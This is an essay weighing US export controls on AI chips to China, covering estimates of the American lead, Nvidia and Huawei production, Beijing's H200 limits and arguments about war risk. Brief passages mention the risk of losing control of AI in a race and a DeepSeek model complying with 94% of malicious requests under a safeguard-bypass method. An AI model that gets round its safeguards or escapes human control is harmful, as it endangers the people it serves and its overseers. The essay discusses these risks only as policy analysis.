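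log 11 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.7 years, or about 21 months

In practice, growth in the Chinese developer's compute and its use of distillation would shorten the gap, though American developers may lengthen it by keeping their best methods secret. A lead in that range is plausible if the 11-fold advantage is real, but the estimate assumes that the controls work.

Ding objects that there are more than two possible futures, because China could match American models and still be slow to use them. Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at about half the American rate, and his research found that armies took decades to reorganise around electricity. Anthropic, by contrast, expects a military to deploy a new AI capability in weeks. Ding is probably right about logistics and factories, but some uses need very little reorganisation. The makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month with access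 to Claude Mythos Preview than in all of 2025, and Anthropic had given the model to selected partners only in April 2026. An attacker with a similar model could presumably move about as fast.

Mallaby told McGuire that a lead of three to six months matters less than how quickly each country puts its models to use. McGuire largely agreed, but thought no advantage in adoption could make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months. If McGuire is right, a control that lengthens the lead from four months to six achieves little, and most of the benefit depends on reaching a much longer lead.

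### Whether a close race makes AI less safe

Anthropic also wants a lead for a reason unrelated to China's government. It argues that if American and Chinese laboratories are level, companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) goes further, warning that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival.

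ChinaTalk asked Amodei how this fitted with years of warnings about racing from people like him. He replied that opponents of American AI laws were "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down alone. He said a country can stay ahead either by accelerating, which leaves less time to be careful, or by holding back its adversary. With a two-year lead, American developers might spend six months making sure their systems were safe and still be ahead. He added that the plan might be futile.

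Anthropic supports this with figures on Chinese safety practice. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. US government testers found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese models but do not show that a close race caused the difference.

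Some experimental evidence on that question comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which pairs of people played a game where a "safe" move took them forward 1 step and an "unsafe" move 1.5. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. Across 338 participants, those who were behind played unsafe more often and those who were ahead less often, as Amodei would predict.

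But the effect was weak. It was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113), and the researchers looked for it only after the data had failed to support their planned hypotheses. It also held only for people who had been playing safe. Among those who had just played unsafe, being further ahead did not reduce unsafe play and may have increased it. Whether the opponent had just played unsafe was a much better predictor of unsafe play. And if the finding does apply to countries, a policy that keeps China behind would make Chinese developers less careful even as it made American ones more careful.

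Ding also doubts that a large American lead is safer. He cites *Racing to the precipice* (2016), a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which adding competitors can reduce danger under some conditions. But that result is about the number of competitors rather than the size of the lead, so it does little to settle whether a large lead is safer.

### Who supports the policy without the safety argument

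Many supporters of the controls would back them even if there were no risk of AI escaping human control. *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, by Smith and Burack (2025) of the conservative Heritage Foundation, never mentions that risk. Smith and Burack want to "protect and prolong" a US advantage during a critical period. They argue that chip sales would help China build better models and modernise its military, and that every chip made for China uses factory capacity that American companies need.

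McGuire also makes a security case. He said the Biden administration wanted as large a lead as possible, and never relied on AI improving itself in a sudden explosion. It judged that managing AI jointly with China would be "profoundly more risky" than having a significant US advantage. He doubted that Beijing would cooperate in good faith, because it sees arms control as a tool America used to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War. But he left room for narrow technical cooperation, like the help America quietly gave the Soviets with locks to prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

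Some people who are more worried than Amodei about AI itself still want the controls. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI safety, endorses Amodei's opposition to chip sales but objects to the adversarial framing and to Anthropic's part in the race.

The groups could disagree if circumstances changed. If China offered a verifiable agreement to slow AI in exchange for chips, a safety advocate would have a strong reason to accept, but all of Smith and Burack's reasons for refusing would still apply. If American companies used their lead only to go faster, a safety advocate would lose the main reason for wanting that lead, while a security hawk might welcome the extra speed.

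### Whether the lead would go to safety

American companies also race each other, and slowing China does nothing about that. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing companies with no Chinese rival. Each gains if it gets to very powerful AI first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates for everyone. In the model, the companies get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule that served their joint interests.

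The inputs are illustrative. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which the common rule cuts to about 4%. If each company instead had to spend a quarter of its compute on safety but could choose its research speed, the risk would be about 54%. When only one company slows down, the others slow only part of the way.

With these numbers, even the longest lead Anthropic hopes for would be too short for the safest course. Suppose Chinese developers enter the dangerous period 24 months after American ones and race through it in 18. They would finish in month 42, while American companies that kept to the common rule would finish in month 69, more than two years later. With too few chips, Chinese developers would need longer than 18 months, but they would have to take more than 45 to finish second. Amodei's six months of extra care would fit within the lead, but six months might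 not be enough.

Amodei proposes to restrain the domestic race through legislation. He told ChinaTalk that one law can bind all American companies, whereas countries cannot be bound in this way. In June 2026 he proposed mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models, and he has since called for limits on the pace of frontier development. But Congress would have to act, and a long lead over China might make it feel less urgency as well as less fear. Anthropic's own favourable scenario does not describe anyone using the lead to slow down. The gap is still growing in 2028, which suggests that American companies have kept developing AI at full speed.

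### Whether democratic control can be assumed

A lead held by American companies is a democratic lead only if voters, courts and legislators can control what those companies and the government do with AI. Amodei does not assume they can. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he warned that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse, and that US agencies can buy personal data in bulk and analyse it with AI. He wants Congress to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and close the loophole that allows these data purchases. He also wrote that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, presumably including his own.

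Mowshowitz doubts that such safeguards would be enough. Democracies have succeeded partly because governments needed their people to work, fight and carry out orders, and very capable AI could remove that need in any country. He also thinks the United States is the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to its new model, Claude Fable 5, and the model went offline three days after its release, as ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* recounted. The episode showed that an elected government can already restrain a powerful company within a week, though it did so without a new law or a public explanation.

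These worries weaken the claim that an American lead would put AI under democratic rules, because Congress has yet to write many of those rules. The comparison with China still stands, since Americans can vote out their government and sue it, while Chinese citizens can do much less to hold theirs to account.

### Slowing or only a lead

Amodei's stated goal requires only a lead over China, and he treats slowing China as a means to that goal. In a footnote to his 2025 essay, he wrote that the aim was to prevent China from gaining military dominance, not to deny it the benefits of AI in science and medicine. In September 2026 he was calling for measures that would slow China enough to widen America's lead, according to *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), a report on the Chinese reaction by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

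Slowing China is almost essential, though, for someone who wants the lead for safety. Smith and Burack could get the advantage they want if American companies simply moved faster, but Amodei wants those companies to have time to be careful. If they pause for six months, their lead shrinks by six months unless Chinese developers lose six months too.

It is also hard to say when the slowing should stop. Chhabra wants to keep China behind in chips for as long as possible. McGuire said that a longer lead is always better and that the United States should slow China where it can without hurting itself. Their goals, like Sullivan's in 2022, have no stopping point, so in practice the policy may look much like slowing China for its own sake.

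The promise in Amodei's footnote is also hard to keep, because a general chip shortage delays medical research as well as military work. By June 2026 he was proposing a coalition of democracies that would share chips and the benefits of AI among its members, deny chips to adversaries and make it "less and less attractive" to stay outside. China could in principle join if it gave up AI-powered repression. Until then, it would go without some of those benefits as part of the pressure to change.

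## The case for selling chips to China

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also wants America to stay ahead in AI, but thinks keeping American chips out of China makes this harder. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, have made similar arguments. Trump accepted the argument over the objections of legislators and parts of his own government, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026).

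Part of the argument is that Chinese sales could fund Nvidia's research. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* reports that Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia spent about $13 billion on research, a tenth of its revenue. At that rate, $50 billion of Chinese sales would pay for another $5 billion of research. But this works only if the Chinese sales add to Nvidia's other sales. When factories can't make enough chips for everyone, selling a chip to China means an American company doesn't get it, and Nvidia's revenue hardly changes.

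Nvidia's sales in China could also hurt Huawei. Designing a chip costs about the same whether a company sells a hundred thousand or a million of them, so a large home market makes each new design easier to pay for. Customers also find faults that the maker can correct in the next chip. Huawei expected about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Supporters of sales argue that bans push Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, which can later use the revenue to compete with Nvidia abroad.

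Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) adds that future AI services will probably split their work between a data center and devices such as phones, cars and factory equipment. Huawei already sells many devices in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. If its data center chips were nearly as good as America's, companies there would have a reason to buy everything from Huawei. The commentary recommends selling China highly capable chips, though not the best ones, to weaken its incentive to develop its own.

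### Why it is expensive to leave Nvidia

Lutnick's hope that Chinese developers would become "addicted" to American technology depends mainly on software. Most AI researchers write their models in a general framework such as PyTorch, and their code is much the same whichever chip runs it. The framework carries out each step by calling a kernel, a small program written for one family of chips. Nvidia and many outside programmers have been writing kernels for Nvidia chips since 2007, using a programming system called CUDA.

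A fast kernel has to suit the chip it runs on. The programmer decides how to cut a large table of numbers into pieces that fit in the small, fast memory next to the processing units, and when to fetch the next piece so that the units don't sit idle. Huawei's Ascend chips have different processing units from Nvidia's, different amounts of fast memory and their own programming system, CANN. A CUDA kernel won't run on them, and a simple translation often runs slowly because it still divides the work to suit an Nvidia chip.

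Suppose a Huawei chip has the same rated speed as an Nvidia chip and costs 30% less, but a company's translated software gets only 60% as much work out of it. Each unit of work then costs 0.7 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.17 times as much on the Huawei chip, even before counting what the company pays its engineers for the translation.

Training is harder to switch to new chips than running a finished model. Thousands of chips have to exchange results continually for weeks, and small rounding differences between two kinds of chip can add up and spoil the run. A company has to retest all of this before it trusts new chips with its most expensive project. Until recently, Chinese companies mostly preferred Nvidia's chips for training, though some already used Huawei's to run models, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

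Each new user also slightly improves a chip's software for later users by reporting bugs and publishing kernels. CUDA has had this advantage for almost two decades. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* reports that CANN has more than four million developers, but describes its ecosystem as much smaller than CUDA's.

The same process can work for Huawei, which is why supporters of sales think time matters. Once a large Chinese company has moved its software to Huawei's chips, it has done most of the work and has little reason to move back. Others can also reuse what it built. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that the developers of vLLM Ascend, an open-source program for running models on Huawei's chips, already list support for DeepSeek's V4-Pro model. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy,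 describes a possible outcome in which domestic platforms have locked developers in and the industry has completed its "de-Nvidia-fication". At that point, lifting every US control might not bring the customers back.

### Huang's testimony

Huang made the argument to several House committees at a closed hearing on 1 December 2026. In the text CBS News published as *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*, he said the United States is best off when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, because this gives American AI models a route to new users and can give the US government more say over who gets the most advanced technology. He warned that restrictions can give companies like Huawei "a protected home market" in which to grow, develop rival standards and spread Chinese influence. He compared this to 5G mobile networks, where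 he thinks America ceded leadership to China.

He said that national security must set the boundaries on sales, and that America should always get the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than any other country.

Two days later Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee. His written text, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), reduces the principle about American infrastructure to one sentence that omits Huawei, 5G and the protected home market. He told the senators that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics. Most of the rest concerned smuggling, compliance and the Megaspeed affair.

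His position on which chips to sell had also softened. In December 2025 he told reporters that Nvidia could not "degrade the chips" it sold to China because Chinese buyers would not accept them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*. On 30 November 2026, the day before the House hearing, Nvidia said it was confident that Congress and the administration could set "appropriate limits" on which chips to export and how many, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. It also backed legislation to authorise the new rules on remote access. Huang was under investigation and had just got his job back, so the change probably reflects political pressure more than a new view about Huawei.

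The comparison with 5G has a weakness that the testimony doesn't address. Huawei could make enough network equipment for China and for export, but so far it can't make enough AI chips for China. In Anthropic's second scenario for 2028, American chip sales to China help Huawei abroad by freeing its chips for export.

### Nvidia's financial interest

Nvidia would profit directly from the policy Huang recommends. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, skipped a meeting with him in 2025 and told reporters he did not consider Huang "an objective, credible source" on chip sales. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, accused Huang of risking national security for profit, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. She also said that Nvidia had lobbied successfully in 2025 to remove new chip restrictions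 from the annual defence bill.

Chip sales to China bring in large sums, but they are a small share of Nvidia's revenue. The company sold China $2.4 billion of its Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). That is only about 4% even of the $57 billion in total revenue Nvidia made in the same quarter of 2025. Nvidia has more to gain from the sales it hopes to make later and from keeping Chinese developers on CUDA.

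Nvidia has a stake in this debate, so its estimates need checking, though they may still be right. The Wire China found that Nvidia gave the US government a report estimating that Huawei would sell 1 million AI chips in 2025, far more than Lutnick had told Congress to expect. A high estimate suits Nvidia because a strong Huawei makes a ban look pointless. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, replied that Huawei's chips are nowhere near as good as Nvidia's and that Huawei can't make nearly enough of them to compete globally.

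Later figures suggest the government's estimate was too low. US officials had expected Huawei to produce at most about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, but the research firm IDC counted more than 300,000 AI chips shipped in the first half alone. IDC may have included weaker models, and Huawei may have sold some from stock. Still, Nvidia was probably closer on the number of chips, though McGuire's point about their quality still holds.

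### Whether bans make China try harder

The central factual claim in the case for selling is that denying China chips speeds up its self-reliance. People who argue about this often confuse whether the controls raise China's effort (the money, engineers and political attention it gives to making its own chips) with whether they raise its output of chips. A government can double its spending and still get few additional chips if it can't buy the machines to make them.

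China was already working hard to make its own chips before the controls. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) notes that the Chinese government has given top priority to self-sufficiency in advanced chipmaking for many years. The government set up a national chip investment fund with about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and a second with 204 billion in 2019. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, four years before the United States restricted AI chip exports.

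A third fund followed in 2024, with 344 billion yuan. It was 69% larger than the second fund, which had been 47% larger than the first. The larger increase is some sign of extra effort after 2022, but the comparison is imperfect because US sanctions on the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei had already alarmed Beijing before it set up the second fund. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) finds that the controls correlate with faster Chinese chip production. Because spending was already rising, this correlation can't show how much of the speedup the controls caused.

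The controls have had a clearer effect on private companies. Beijing wanted them to buy Chinese chips, but they had good reasons to prefer Nvidia's, and the US has been removing that choice. On 18 November 2026, two days after BIS published its rule on remote access, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that all Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic chips. He expected the controls to "speed up" China's chip industry (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the next day that the company's work on domestic computing power was ahead of its original expectations.

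Executives have a reason to sound confident on earnings calls, but their companies are also shifting spending to Chinese chips. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reports that all three are redirecting part of their 2027 spending. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia's chips and is considering moving up to half of that to Chinese suppliers. Half of 30 billion yuan is about $2.2 billion, nearly a fifth of what Huawei expected to earn from all its AI chips in 2026. However, Tencent may spend much of it on chips from Enflame, a smaller chipmaker it backs.

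So Huang is probably right that the controls make Chinese companies try harder to replace American chips, at least among the companies that buy chips. American Affairs, a US policy journal, finds a similar change among Chinese makers of chipmaking tools, who now work largely to help replace Nvidia and other American suppliers in AI.

### Whether China makes more chips as a result

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that Huawei would produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on assumptions that favour Huawei. It assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025 (double the highest public estimates), 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027.

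Those percentages fall even though Huawei makes five times as many chips. If its chips were no better in 2027 than in 2025, Nvidia's output would have to grow more than twelvefold in two years for the percentages to fall that far. The forecast therefore depends on Nvidia's growth at least as much as on Huawei's problems, and the Chinese industry could grow quickly even as its share falls.

Other estimates for 2026 are similar or lower. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites an estimate that the United States would produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips and Huawei 62,000 to 160,000, or about 1 to 2% of the US total. Most of these analysts favour strict controls, but their numbers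 agree fairly well.

The lower quality of Chinese chips explains part of the gap. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, is still weaker than Nvidia's H100 from 2022, according to Feith. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), the best American chips are about five times as powerful as the best Chinese ones, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects the ratio to reach about 17 by late 2027, as TrendForce reports.

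Epoch AI considers a shortage of high-bandwidth memory the main near-term limit on Huawei's production of AI chips. A finished AI chip combines processors with stacks of this memory, and each of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips uses eight stacks, according to Futurum's *Escape Velocity*. The US restricted exports of the memory to China in December 2024, and China's main producer, CXMT, has only recently begun to make it.

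Futurum is more optimistic about China. It says CXMT is shipping memory in 2026 equivalent to what South Korea's SK Hynix shipped in volume in 2024, which puts China one product cycle behind. This contradicts Epoch AI less than it seems to, because a company can be one generation behind in design and still make far too few stacks.

Lithography limits the processors China can make. ASML's most advanced machines, which China can't buy, use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine circuits in a single pass. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to print the same layer several times with older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations considers SMIC stuck at the "7-nanometre" generation, which TSMC reached in 2018. A Chinese analyst Tao interviewed for the state newspaper Global Times also called the most advanced lithography machines a remaining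 bottleneck.

SMIC is still expanding. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that its most advanced lines will be able to process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025, and does not expect SMIC to be Huawei's bottleneck. SMIC's headline figure of 1.12 million wafers a month is much less relevant to AI because it includes wafers for less advanced chips. It is given in eight-inch wafers, which have less than half the area of the twelve-inch wafers used for advanced chips. In those units, 60,000 advanced wafers are 135,000, or about 12% of the total.

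The companies that moved their budgets to Chinese chips in November may struggle to spend the money. Sources told Reuters that domestic factories can't yet keep pace with demand. TSMC has also suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers, because the November rule closed a route by which they could use its factories without individual licences. Three sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow.

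Huang's argument is about chips, but the limits on Huawei's output come mainly from controls on memory and chipmaking tools, so these figures don't directly refute him. A ban on Nvidia's chips raises demand for Huawei's, and the other controls stop Huawei from meeting it. If the US banned the chips but sold China the machines to make its own, the ban might well speed up China's self-reliance. With both kinds of control in place, the extra demand probably leads mostly to longer queues and higher prices for a few years. It could raise output later, once higher prices have paid for new factories and better memory. Alibaba's Wu expects production of the company's own chips to increase substantially in 2027 or 2028.

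The shortage also weakens the claim that Nvidia's sales take business from Huawei. Huawei already has orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent that Chinese factories can barely fill. As long as Huawei can sell everything it makes, an H200 sold to Alibaba adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. Dario Amodei made a similar point in January 2026, writing that China is determined to build its own industry either way and that chip sales would only give it "a big boost" in the meantime. But sales may slow the growth of Huawei's software, CANN, since developers who can get enough Nvidia chips have little reason to learn it.

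### Who was winning the Chinese market in 2026

Huang said in 2025 that the Chinese market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry". IDC's figures for the first half of 2026, reported by Baptista and Pan, in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, show a market that was shrinking for Nvidia but far from closed:

| Company | Share of AI chips shipped in China, January to June 2026 |
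|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% (678,000 chips) |
| Huawei | 28% (572,000 chips) |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% |
| Hygon | 3% |

Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 chips in a year, or 44%, while Huawei's rose by at most about 270,000. Other Chinese companies filled much of the remaining gap, and total shipments still grew by about 5%. As Huang had warned, Chinese suppliers gained while Nvidia retreated.

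But these are counts of chips, and a Chinese chip that replaces an Nvidia one is usually less powerful. IDC doesn't specify which Nvidia products it counted, or whether it included smuggled ones, so nobody can convert the shares into computing power. Most of the growth also came from chips other than GPUs, including many designed to run models rather than train them. Software for running models is the easiest to move to another company's chips, so Nvidia would expect to lose those customers first.

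Outside China, Huawei has made much less progress. According to Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026), Nvidia's chips account for roughly half of all AI chips installed worldwide and as much as two thirds of the computing power. The paper still considers Huawei the most credible foreign challenger.

### Beijing's limits on the H200

A plan to make China dependent on American chips needs the Chinese government to let companies buy them. Within days of Trump approving the H200 in December 2025, Sacks told Bloomberg that China was rejecting the chip because it wanted semiconductor independence. Chinese companies needed their own government's approval to import compliant Nvidia chips. By spring, shipments had stalled while Beijing promoted Chinese hardware (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, 2026). In August, Nvidia told US regulators that the Chinese government had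 restricted sales of some H200 products that the United States had licensed.

Beijing did not stop the trade completely, since Nvidia later reported the $2.4 billion of Hopper sales. It seems to have wanted some American chips while its own were scarce, without letting them take over the market. That policy is sensible for China but creates a problem for Lutnick's plan, because Chinese officials can let in enough H200s to relieve a shortage, reserve other orders for Huawei, and cut imports as domestic production grows.

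China's restrictions do support one part of Huang's argument. If Nvidia's sales did nothing to hold back Huawei, Beijing would have little reason to turn away better chips that its companies want to buy. Chinese officials apparently believe American competition would slow their own chipmakers, so they are unlikely to permit much of it.

Nvidia has given Chinese buyers another reason for caution, after the US government's reversals on the H20. On 17 November 2026 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China even though the US still permitted it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Huang returned six days later, but Nvidia had already left Chinese data center sales out of its forecast. A Chinese company that had planned its 2027 models around the H200 would have to find other chips, most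 likely Chinese ones.

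## The case against making China's slowdown a goal

Other critics object more to the purpose of the controls than to their effect on Nvidia's market share. They accept that the United States should keep weapons technology from China's armed forces, but they don't think it should try to slow China's general technical progress. Alvin Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* states this position most plainly. Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, would limit the controls to military threats and to cyber, biological, radioactive, nuclear and explosive dangers.

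Susan Thornton, formerly the State Department's senior official for East Asia, made a similar argument in *Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI Through Chip Controls?*, a 2025 debate hosted by Open to Debate. She defended the 2019 control that keeps ASML's best lithography machines out of China, because America's partners had agreed to it and Beijing understood the reason. She also said it effectively prevents China from making advanced chips. So even opponents of making the slowdown a goal accept considerable slowing if the control covers one product and many countries support it.

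### Keeping chips from the military

Narrow controls work only if officials can tell military uses from civilian ones. Paul Triolo, who leads technology policy at the business consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks the leading Chinese AI companies are clearly on the civilian side. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, he finds no evidence that DeepSeek directly supports the Chinese government, and notes that it had only 139 engineers and researchers when it released its R1 model. He adds that every country's military borrows from civilian industry, and that American AI companies work openly with the US military.

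Defenders of the controls reply that a civilian buyer does not guarantee civilian use. The historian Chris Miller points out that the same chips run chatbots as well as defence and intelligence systems (Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*). Nothing in an H200 limits what its owner can use it for. The owner could lend it to the army for a week, and an inspector who came the week after would find it running civilian software.

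Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are all on a Pentagon list of companies with likely ties to the Chinese military, according to the Atlantic Council. Alibaba denies this, and Triolo notes that the Pentagon withdrew an updated list in February 2026 under pressure from the White House. But Graylin concedes that the Chinese state can direct these companies when it believes critical national interests are at stake.

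Chinese companies often publish their models, which makes separation harder still. Even if inspectors could account for every chip Alibaba bought, the army could download the models Alibaba had trained on them. Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, probably correctly, that no military-linked Chinese company would send sensitive data to a foreign data center. But a developer can train a general model there without secret data, and the army can add its own data at home.

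The defenders are therefore right that chips sold to a large Chinese AI company would probably help the army somewhat. A general shortage is less certain to keep the army weak, because a government that can direct companies can also supply its army first and leave civilian users with most of the shortage.

Armies may not need the newest models. Graylin cites reports that American forces planned operations in Iran with a 20-month-old version of Claude, because approving a model for classified work can take more than a year. A delay of a few months in China's newest models would make little difference to its army if Chinese agencies approve models nearly as slowly, but Graylin thinks they are faster.

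### How much slowing is enough

Triolo said in the debate that nobody had stated the goal of the controls very clearly. He has since said that officials did no cost-benefit analysis before the October 2022 rules and never settled what counts as "advanced". They drew the line for processors at the 16/14-nanometre generation, when leading manufacturers had already moved on to 7 and 5 nanometres. Officials changed the limits after Nvidia designed chips to fit them. He said supporters first expected results within a few years and later spoke of a decade.

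Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, who argued for the controls, replied that the goal was clearly to slow China's progress so that American and allied companies could take the lead. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* similarly says that the controls are really about AI rather than chips, and are half of a strategy to widen the gap in compute.

Both answers give the controls a purpose, but neither specifies how large a lead the United States needs. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, recently asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be before it could comfortably slow its own AI development. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. Without one, officials can't judge whether keeping a control for another year is worth the downsides.

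Triolo puts the cost of disruption to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars, but gives no breakdown. Gorman replied that Nvidia is short of supply, not customers. That is a fair answer for Nvidia, but it doesn't apply to American makers of chipmaking equipment, who have lost Chinese orders they could have filled.

Vagueness is only a weak reason to abandon a goal, because the goal can be defined better. Triolo proposes a better definition, in which what counts as "advanced" changes as the industry progresses. He suggests drawing the line at Nvidia's Rubin chips, due in 2026, or its Feynman chips, due in 2028, and removing the controls on memory. Even the stricter line, at Rubin, would lift the controls on the B200, whose total processing performance (TPP) of 36,000 is far above the January 2026 limit of 21,000. The proposal resembles the Cold War practice that Sullivan rejected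 in 2022. It would still deliberately hold Chinese developers back, though by less than the existing controls do.

### Whether the controls make war more likely

Triolo's most serious charge is that the controls raise the risk of war between the United States and China. His Cairo Review essay starts from the belief, now common in Washington, that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work) will gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. Nobody will know exactly when a company reaches that point, so a government that thinks its rival is close might act early, with a cyberattack or even a military strike on data centers. And because American companies get their best chips from TSMC, Beijing might move against Taiwan when it otherwise would not.

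The controls also reduce what China would lose in such a war. If Chinese companies could buy TSMC's best chips, an invasion would put their own supply at risk, but if they can't, it would mainly hurt their American competitors. Triolo similarly argued in the debate that a self-sufficient China would depend less on Taiwan.

Will Hurd, a former congressman and CIA officer who argued alongside Gorman, replied that Taiwan's chip factories would be a strategic objective of any invasion anyway, and saw no reason to help an adversary in the meantime.

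Neither side offered evidence of how much chips affect Chinese leaders' thinking about Taiwan, which Beijing claimed long before anyone made chips there. The race itself also creates fear that a rival will develop powerful AI first, and that fear would remain even if the United States sold China every chip it wanted. More sales might just shift some of it to Washington. But Triolo's point about China's stake in TSMC does follow from the controls, and his opponents didn't really answer it.

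Graylin concedes that if the two countries did go to war, the controls might buy the United States time to adapt, coordinate with allies and harden its forces. The same policy could then make war slightly more likely and leave America better prepared for it, and nobody has a good estimate of either effect.

China has already retaliated economically. On 4 April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, which American missile guidance systems need. Triolo blames the US export controls and says Beijing had been working on such a licensing system since 2022. But China acted two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so the chip controls can't be the only cause.

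### Whether AI can be contained

Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser, a former chief financial officer of the US intelligence community, argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (2026) that the United States can't contain frontier AI as it might contain enriched uranium. They were responding to the government order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that anyone could download and advertised it as free of borders. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open models made up under 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

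However, the June order restricted a model, and models are much harder to contain than chips because anyone who has the weights can copy them in minutes. Chips such as the H200 can't be copied that way, which makes them fairly similar to uranium, even if smugglers get some through. The OpenRouter figures may also reflect price more than quality, since Graylin says recent Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as their American rivals. He estimates that China is two to three months behind. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at about six months and argues that China couldn't keep up without American hardware.

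Graylin disputes the logic of denial too. He thinks Washington treats AI as a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. He prefers the stag hunt as a model. In that game, two hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare each alone, so both gain from cooperating if each trusts the other to do so. He says America is chasing the stag (superintelligence) alone while China collects hares by putting ordinary AI to work. But in a stag hunt a lone hunter can't catch the stag, and people who want a long American lead believe one country can reach superintelligence alone. Graylin allows that the national security side of AI is closer to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which again raises the problem of separating it from the commercial side.

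He proposes matching every dollar spent on denial with a greater investment in preparing the country for AI. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* suggests modelling help for displaced workers on the GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education after the Second World War. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that focusing on keeping advanced models from bad actors may draw money and political effort away from improving cyber defences.

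But ending chip controls would free little public money, because most of their cost is companies' lost sales. Delay and preparation can also support each other. If a hostile group gets an AI as good at hacking as Claude Mythos six months later than it otherwise would, hospitals and banks have six more months to fix their software, though the delay helps little if they don't use it.

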